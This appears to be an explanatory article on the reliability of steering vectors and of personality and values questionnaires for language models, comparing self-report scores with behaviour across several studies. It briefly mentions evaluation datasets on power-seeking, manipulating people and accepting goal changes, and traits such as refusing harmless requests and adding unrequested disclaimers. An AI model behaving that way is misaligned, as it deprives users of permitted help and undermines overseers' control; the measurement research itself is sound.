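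$$v = t + (2q - 1)\,w$$

When the trait answer is always "Yes", the vector contains all of $w$, the direction for saying "Yes". If $w$ is three times as long as the trait direction $t$ and at right angles to it, adding this vector mostly pushes the model towards saying "Yes". If the trait answer is "Yes" for 80% of questions and "No" for the other 20%, the vector still contains 60% of $w$, while an even split removes it. Reverse-keyed items cancel a tendency to agree in the same way.

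Researchers can balance the letters A and B by swapping the options, but to balance "Yes" and "No" they need statements with opposite meanings. In the set on manipulating people to reach a goal, for example, one statement is a promise to be open about one's motives, so "No" is the answer that indicates the trait.

### Steering with balanced labels

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested whether balancing the answers is enough. They computed steering vectors for 40 datasets, nearly all from the Perez collection, in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They split the answers that express the trait evenly between A and B and, where it applied, between "Yes" and "No".

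To measure the effect on a test item, they recorded $m$, the model's log odds of the trait answer over the other one, at seven values of $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the item's steerability. With a slope of 1, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 would lift the probability of the trait answer from 50% to 73%. A negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the trait.

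Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and all 40 datasets contained some negative slopes. In many datasets, almost half of the items moved the wrong way. Earlier studies had reported averages over whole datasets, which do not show this.

Tan and colleagues then grouped the items by the label of the trait answer. If balancing had worked, the average slope would have been the same in every group, but it often differed greatly. Models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". There was no overall pattern for the letters A and B. Steering worked better when B was the trait answer in a dataset about whether a model would accept a change to its goals, but better when A was the trait answer in one about self-awareness.

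An invented example shows how a label effect can turn half the items around. Suppose the slope is

$$0.5 + 1.0\,k_i$$

where $k_i$ is now $+1$ when A is the trait answer and $-1$ when B is. Half of the items have a slope of 1.5 and the other half a slope of −0.5. At $\lambda = 1$, a model that was undecided would choose the trait answer 82% of the time in the first half and 38% in the second. The average slope is still 0.5, so the vector seems to work.

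Labels explain only part of the variance in slopes. Tan and colleagues plot this share but give no overall figure. They describe it as large for some datasets, while in others most of the variance remains unexplained.

A label effect may survive balancing because the label's contribution isn't equally strong in both groups. If it is $1.2w$ when A is the trait answer and $-0.8w$ when B is, the average still contains $0.2w$. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the vector encodes the spurious cue. But the vector could also be free of the cue, and the model could respond to it differently depending on the label. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could estimate the direction from B to A on items unrelated to the trait, remove it from the steering vector, and check whether the label effect disappears.

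The datasets that were hard to steer in one model were mostly hard to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the items, and poor item quality may be one cause. However, steerability can't reveal every fault in a dataset. If the answer key for a whole category is inverted, it is inverted in both the training and test items, so the steering vector scores well even though it pushes the model toward the opposite of the behavior it is named after.

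Tan and colleagues also computed vectors under one prompt and used them under another, such as one telling the model that it believed humans were watching it. Datasets that steered well under the original prompt usually did so under the new one, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. This is weaker evidence for a real trait direction than it seems, because the items kept their lettered options under both prompts, so a label component in the vector could have carried over too.

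### When the items point in different directions

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) looked for a way to predict which datasets steering would fail on. (The study of yes/no questions about legal texts is by a different Braun.) The thesis used 36 of the datasets and the same Llama 2 model, with 250 items to compute each vector and 500 to test it. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of the test items, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

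Steering worked best with datasets whose individual differences $d_i$ pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this by the cosine similarity between each $d_i$ and the average $v$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A typical $d_i$ was about twice as long as $v$ in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel when averaged, leaving a shorter $v$.

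Braun regards the label effect as one case of this more general problem. The earlier example supports that view. With $w$ three times as long as $t$, balanced labels and no noise, each $d_i$ is $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.2$ times as long as $v$ and has a cosine similarity with it of only 0.32. But low agreement could equally mean that the items concern several different inclinations. Comparing items that share a label would help show which explanation is right. If their differences agree closely with each other but not with the differences for items with the other label, the label is the likely cause.

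High agreement can also mislead. If the trait answer is "Yes" in every item, each difference in the example equals $t + w$ and the cosine similarity is 1, even though most of the shared direction comes from the label. Cronbach's alpha has the same weakness on a scale without reverse-keyed items, so a high value of either measure is informative only if the keying is balanced.

Steering towards the trait answers also worked better when their activations were well separated from those of the other answers along the direction of $v$. In the datasets where steering worked badly, the two groups overlapped. Braun found that standard classifiers could still separate them along other directions, but tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations they had learned from. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a straight boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, even if they are assigned to the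 two groups at random, so this result is weak evidence that the model represents the trait in a way that $v$ misses.

Changing the prompts did not solve the problem. Braun computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which included an instruction to show the behaviour or five worked examples. Vectors for the same trait could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. No kind of prompt was clearly best, and with every kind, 29% to 43% of test items moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours, but acknowledges that the thesis establishes only correlations. Items with several meanings would produce the same pattern.

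### Steered answers and ordinary answers

It would be a mistake to infer from these results that a model's ordinary answers follow the labels. Over the range that Tan and colleagues tested, an item's log odds are roughly

$$m_i(\lambda) = m_i(0) + b_i \lambda$$

where $b_i$ is the slope. An ordinary answer depends only on $m_i(0)$. A-bias, the preference for the label A in the census study, is part of $m_i(0)$, while Tan and colleagues found their label effect in $b_i$. A model could answer every item by its content and still be easier to steer towards B. Conversely, a model could favour A on every item and be equally easy to steer towards either letter. An evaluator who wants to know whether labels affect ordinary answers still has to reorder the options.

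Successful steering shows that adding the vector can make one answer more likely, and subtracting it usually makes the other more likely. This isn't evidence that the model has the trait either. For example, the datasets include Hinduism, Islam and Christianity, and steering a model towards agreeing with each of them wouldn't show that it believes in all three.

Activations can help show whether a model's answers reflect a single inclination. A model that gives the power-seeking answer to 60% of the items gets the same score whether or not its activations on those items have anything in common. If the differences $d_i$ point in many directions despite balanced labels, there is less reason to treat the 60% as a measure of one inclination. The check requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Both studies also relied mainly on chat models from 2023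 and early 2024.

Both studies also measured steering by which of two options the model chose. Tan and colleagues consider free text the more important setting and cite earlier work in which results in the two settings generally agreed. That agreement was an average across items, so it doesn't establish that a vector with a strong label effect would change what a model writes when there are no labels.

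## Comparing questionnaire scores with behaviour

Someone who reads that a model scored high on agreeableness usually wants to know how it will treat people. To find out whether the score predicts this, researchers have to measure how the model behaves when it isn't being asked to describe itself, and compare the result with the score.

The best-known evidence in favour of questionnaires comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), which tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, all now old.

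### The case for valid scores

One set of answers is not enough to calculate a correlation, so the researchers had each model simulate 1,250 respondents. Each respondent was a different combination of one of 50 short self-descriptions (with lines such as "I like to remodel homes"), one of five ways to introduce the test statement, and one of five versions of the answer scale. Each answered the 300-item inventory that Meyer and colleagues later used, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 tests of related properties such as aggression and creativity.

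A model had to meet four requirements. Its answers had to be reliable, as measured by Cronbach's alpha and two similar statistics. Its scores for the same trait had to correlate across the two inventories (convergent validity). These correlations had to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average (discriminant validity). Its trait scores also had to relate to its scores on the other tests as people's do (criterion validity), so that more agreeable respondents, for example, reported less aggression.

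| Model | Same trait on two inventories | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

All six base models failed. Five of the 12 instruction-tuned models reached the margin of 0.40 and got at least fair ratings on the other requirements: GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, and the three Flan-PaLM models with 62 billion parameters or more.

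The margin helps guard against response bias. A habit of agreeing would tend to make scores for different traits rise together too, so it can't easily produce a high correlation for matching traits alone. But a model could still produce a large margin by recognising what the items are about. If a self-description leads the model to give a sociable answer to a statement about parties in one inventory, the model will probably do the same for a similar statement in the other.

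Serapio-García and colleagues had validated questionnaires against other questionnaires, so they added a measure of behaviour. They had the largest model of each family write social media posts as people with set personalities. The prompts combined adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative" with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" to set each of the five traits at nine levels. Each level was paired with 50 self-descriptions, for a total of 2,250 prompts. Software that estimates personality from text then scored the posts. Across these prompts, the questionnaire scores correlated with the text scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

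### One prompt behind both measures

The 0.67 describes differences between prompts, not between models in their default state. An instruction to be extremely talkative affects both how the model answers the questionnaire and what it posts. If the questionnaire score $Q$ and the text score $T$ had nothing in common except the trait level $L$ in the prompt, their correlation would be

$$r_{QT} = r_{QL} \times r_{LT}$$

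The correlation between text scores and the prompted level ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across models. For questionnaire scores, the correlation with the prompted level averaged 0.80 or more in 11 of the 12 models tested. If these correlations were 0.75 for text and 0.90 for questionnaires, the shared prompt alone would produce a correlation of about 0.68 between the two sets of scores, so it could account for the whole result. This is only a rough check, because the correlations with the prompted level cover just the 450 prompts that targeted the trait in question.

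The experiment is good evidence that a model that follows a persona on a questionnaire also follows it in a post. This is useful to a developer who wants to check that a chatbot has adopted the personality it was given. The experiment doesn't establish that a model's default questionnaire score predicts its default behaviour. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), limits its claim of validity to some models "under specific prompting configurations". Cambridge Judge Business School's less careful publicity piece, *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, presents the method as a scientifically validated personality test framework for popular chatbots.

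### Replies to real queries

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in eight open models that had no persona. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families and had 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered a long and a short questionnaire about ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and hedonism, and a long and a short one about the Big Five personality traits. The researchers presented every answer scale in both directions and averaged the results.

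They measured behaviour with Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. Its developers had 681 people rate how closely the replies matched their own thinking and fill in the two short questionnaires. A reply counts as expressing benevolence if people who identified with it more also tended to score higher on benevolence, with a rank correlation of at least 0.30.

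Song and colleagues did not ask the models to choose a reply. They calculated how probable each reply was as the model's response to the query. For each query, they averaged the log probabilities of the replies that express the value or trait in question. If $n$ queries have at least one such reply, and $\bar{\ell}_q$ is the average for query $q$, the model's score is

$$\frac{\bar{\ell}_1 + \bar{\ell}_2 + \dots + \bar{\ell}_n}{n}$$

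A query with several such replies therefore counts no more than the others.

Each method ranks the ten values and the five traits from strongest to weakest in each model. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, as rank correlations averaged over the eight models.

| Comparison | Values | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
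| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other significantly more than with the replies, both for values (p = 0.004) and for traits (p = 0.016). Results varied greatly between models. The long personality questionnaire and the replies ranked the traits almost identically for Qwen 3 235B (correlation 0.90), but in partly reversed order for Gemma 3 27B (−0.50). With only five traits, swapping a few ranks can change the correlation a lot, so the averages are more informative than any single model's result.

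The researchers also tested whether items about the same value or trait received similar scores. They measured this with $\eta^2$, the share of the variance in item scores that the grouping by construct explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c (\bar{x}_c - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of item $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all items, and $\bar{x}_c$ is the mean of the $n_c$ items about construct $c$. Grouping the items at random would give 0.231 for the 40 value items and 0.093 for the 44 personality items. The models' questionnaire answers averaged 0.526 and 0.492, but their replies did no better than random grouping for either values or traits. A model might therefore endorse every statement about benevolence without being consistently more likely to write benevolent replies.

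### Recognising and hiding the construct

One explanation for this contrast is that questionnaire items make it obvious which trait they measure. The item "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" contains a direct clue to agreeableness, while a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly film night with a friend does not.

To test this, Song and colleagues gave seven of the models a questionnaire item or a reply, along with the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the text measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true matches the model found. The average was 0.83 for the long personality questionnaire, 0.69 for the long values questionnaire and 0.09 for the replies. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.33, 0.18 and 0.12 respectively. For replies, they asked what the text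 "primarily" measured, which is a stricter standard. However, a check based only on text similarity showed the same pattern, matching 77% to 81% of questionnaire items to the right definition, compared with 11% to 26% of replies.

A respondent should react to the word "forgiving", just as to "insult", so recognising the construct is not in itself a fault. The word causes a problem only if the model uses it to decide how to answer all items of that kind and behaves differently elsewhere. Contamination could help a model do this, but the wording alone may be enough.

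Song and colleagues therefore rewrote all 84 items from the two long questionnaires to make the construct less obvious, while trying to preserve what each item measured. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

| Measure | Personality, original | Personality, rewritten | Values, original | Values, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
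| Recognition by eight models (F1) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Right definition by text similarity | 77.3% | 47.7% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| $\eta^2$ | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.526 | 0.432 |
| $\eta^2$ for random grouping | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.231 | 0.231 |

For personality, $\eta^2$ fell in all eight models (p = 0.004), and the part above the random level shrank by 63%. For values, it fell in only five models (p = 0.078), and that part shrank by 32%, so the result is only suggestive. One reason for the weaker result may be that the models still recognised the rewritten value items almost as well as the originals, so the rewriting removed less of the cue than intended.

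The rewriting could also have changed what the items measure. Someone may be talkative without wanting to keep talking after everyone else has run out of things to say, so the new wording could partly measure persistence or poor social judgement. If people's answers to the rewritten items lost as much structure as the models' answers did, the items would be the likely cause, but if people's answers kept their structure, the models' reliance on obvious wording would be a better explanation.

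Instruction tuning seems to strengthen this reliance, at least for values. Across four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised average $\eta^2$ from 0.417 to 0.613 on the original value items but hardly changed it on the rewritten items, where it went from 0.453 to 0.447. The effect was smaller for the rewritten items in all four pairs, but a one-sided sign test on four pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. Tuning also raised the questionnaire scores for socially approved values in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding reply scores rose in seven and fell in five.

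### Personas in questionnaires and replies

Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents often describe a person in the prompt. Song and colleagues gave seven models eight such personas and measured how each persona shifted the model's ten value scores. They used cosine similarity to compare these shifts with differences between groups in the European Social Survey. A negative similarity means that the model's values shifted in roughly the opposite direction to the difference between the human groups.

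| Persona | Long questionnaire | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Below university level | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The average was 0.60 for the questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. Someone who checked the personas only with a questionnaire would think that most of them worked. Even on the questionnaire, the models' shifts were exaggerated. They were more than three times as large as the human ones, relative to the spread of the values in each profile.

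Song and colleagues interpret the shifts in the replies as incoherent, but there may be another explanation. In the table, the two personas in every pair have values with opposite signs and often similar sizes. This would happen if any persona prompt moved the replies in much the same direction, while the two human groups differed from the average in opposite directions. Subtracting the shift shared by all eight personas would show whether a smaller, more human-like difference remains.

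### Testing the behavioural measure on people

The low agreement between questionnaires and replies is evidence against the questionnaires only if the reply scores are a good measure. Song and colleagues checked this with 559 of the Value Portrait participants. They divided them into five groups, used data from four groups to work out which replies expressed which values, and tested the result on the fifth. People gave higher ratings to replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, for both values and traits (p = 0.001), but the link was very weak, with partial correlations of 0.060 for values and 0.034 for traits. These figures concern single ratings, which are noisy, so they can't be compared directly with the models' rank correlations.

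A second check was whether people's ratings of the replies had the structure that was missing from the models' scores. For values they did, with an $\eta^2$ of 0.084, compared with 0.023 for random grouping and 0.022 for the models. For traits, the human figure of 0.032 was not significantly above the random level of 0.018. The method can therefore detect structure in values, so the lack of it in the models' scores is meaningful. The lack of trait structure in the models' scores is weak evidence that none exists, since the method didn't clearly find any in people's ratings either.

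People also rated replies they could see, whereas the models' scores depend on the probability of a whole text, which falls with every added word. For Qwen 2.5 72B, benevolence scored −161.8 and hedonism −204.9, a gap of about 43. If the average log probability of a token were −1.5, a reply 20 tokens longer would score 30 points lower, whatever value it expressed. When Song and colleagues divided the scores by length, agreement between the long values questionnaire and the replies fell from 0.31 to −0.04. The questionnaires still agreed better with each other than with the replies, but a model's reply profile depends on how the evaluator scores it.

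Different values also appear in replies to different queries, so an unusual subject could lower a value's score. Comparing each reply with the other four replies to the same query would remove this effect.

Some of the replies may be wrongly labelled too. Each reply had only about 46 ratings, so a true correlation of zero would be measured at 0.30 or higher about 2% of the time. Testing 520 replies against 15 values and traits gives 7,800 correlations. If nearly all the true correlations were zero, chance would produce about 170 labels, a third of the 514 in the dataset. The check on held-out participants shows that the labels contain real information, but these errors would weaken any agreement with a questionnaire.

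Finally, the models might never write the fixed replies used in the test. Song and colleagues sampled ten responses from each model and ranked them by probability together with the five fixed replies. The most probable fixed reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15 overall, but 11 for both Gemma models. For the Gemma models, the test therefore often measured preferences among replies that were all less probable than the ten sampled responses.

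### A questionnaire written for models

Questionnaire scores could also differ from behaviour because human personality traits are the wrong terms for describing a chatbot. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about model behaviours such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that rise and fall together, produced five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire's internal consistency was excellent by the usual standards, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every trait.

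To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three language models each rated every reply except those from their own developer's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models. Reliability is how well one half of the human ratings predicts the other half, adjusted for the full number of ratings.

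| Trait | Self-report and people | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Because the human ratings are not perfectly reliable, even a perfect questionnaire could correlate with them only at about 0.79 for guardedness, the square root of the ratings' reliability. The observed correlation of −0.14 is far lower, so noisy ratings don't explain the mismatch between the questionnaire and the ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

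Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, about 70% of the highest value the ratings allowed. But self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12), so it may reflect unrequested additions more than length.

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Estimates for single traits are much less certain because the sample had 25 models. The interval for boldness runs from −0.33 to 0.47, so the questionnaire could be moderately useful for measuring that trait. The ratings also covered only about 12 replies per model.

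Besides rating statements, the models chose between four courses of action in short scenarios about the same tendencies. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, so the ratings did not predict even another kind of self-report. About half of the statements were reverse-keyed, but each statement's direction was inferred from the pattern of answers when the questionnaire was scored. If a response bias raised the ratings of opposite statements together, this procedure would score them in the same direction, and the bias could contribute to the high alpha.

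The results also depended on whether models or people judged the behaviour. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was significant in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.04), and the correlation with the model judges' ratings remained after adjusting for length and formatting. An evaluator who checked this trait only against model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

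### Forced and open answers

Political questionnaires allow a simpler comparison, because an evaluator can ask for the same opinion as a questionnaire answer and as an open-ended response. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues compared the two formats in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Song and colleagues list the paper among earlier work on the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour, and they treat the open-ended opinions as its measure of behaviour.

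A forced format requires the model to pick an option, so it can turn a refusal or a balanced answer into an opinion. Suppose a model always picks "agree" when it must respond to the statement that taxes should be raised. When users ask what it thinks, 80 of its 100 replies describe both sides, 15 support the increase and 5 oppose it. The model looks like a firm supporter on the questionnaire, but it takes a side in only a fifth of its open replies. Both results are accurate for their format, but only the open replies show what users who ask this question will usually read.

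To find out why a model's questionnaire scores differ from its behaviour, an evaluator can change one feature of the prompt at a time. Adding a "no opinion" option shows how much of the difference comes from forcing a choice. Asking for free text about the same statement then removes the option labels, and placing the topic in a realistic request removes the appearance of a questionnaire. It helps to have two people classify the free text independently, because mistaking a summary of one side for support would itself create a difference.

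### Behavioural tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Pengrui Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2026; not the Han of the contamination study) reports a dissociation between models' personality scores and their choices in behavioural tasks. Song and colleagues object that such comparisons often use tasks that closely resemble questionnaires, or that nobody has independently shown to measure the trait. If an agreeableness score fails to predict how a model divides money in a game, the game may measure something other than agreeableness.

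Tasks can also contain the cues that affect questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues conclude that behavioural tasks are "no refuge" from response bias, because consistency on their gambling tasks also disappeared when the risky option was A as often as B. A shared bias can even create agreement between a questionnaire and a task. Let the two scores be

$$q = \theta + b, \qquad t = \varphi + k\,b$$

where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unrelated traits and $b$ is a preference for later options. The questionnaire is entirely forward-keyed with agreement last. In the task, $k$ is $+1$ if the risky option is always B and $-1$ if it is always A. If bias makes up 80% of the variance of both scores, they correlate at 0.8 in one layout and at −0.8 in the other. An evaluator could therefore report strong validity or a striking contradiction just by choosing where to print the risky lottery. Balancing the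 positions in the task removes this effect.

### What can cause a gap

When a questionnaire and a behavioural measure disagree, the questionnaire scores may reflect a cue. An evaluator can test this by changing the suspected cue and keeping the behavioural measure the same. If the cue caused the disagreement, agreement should improve. In Song and colleagues' experiment, average agreement with the replies rose after the rewriting for both values and traits, which supports their explanation. Balancing the keying or reordering the options would test for response bias in the same way.

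The behavioural measure may also be poor. Having several people rate the same reply can show how much raters disagree, and testing respondents for whom the questionnaire is known to work can show whether the measure detects a real connection. Contreras has stronger evidence for guardedness, on which human and model judges largely agreed. Song and colleagues have a positive result in human respondents for values but not for traits.

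Even when both measures are good, questionnaire scores and behaviour can differ because the model behaves differently in different situations. A chatbot may be very cautious about medicine and hardly cautious about code. No single answer to "I tend to be cautious" would then accurately predict its behaviour in both. To detect this, an evaluator can measure behaviour in two sets of situations and correlate the results across models. If the correlation is only 0.2, a general score could at best correlate with behaviour in either set at about $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, even with perfect ratings.

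Contreras calculated reliability by dividing each model's ratings at random, which mixes disagreement between raters with differences in a model's behaviour between prompts. The 0.31 for deference could reflect either. Having the same people rate replies to several prompts would distinguish the two. If behaviour does depend on the situation, the questionnaire should ask about particular situations, such as "When a user asks about drug doses, I add a warning", and the evaluator should compare each answer with replies to such requests.
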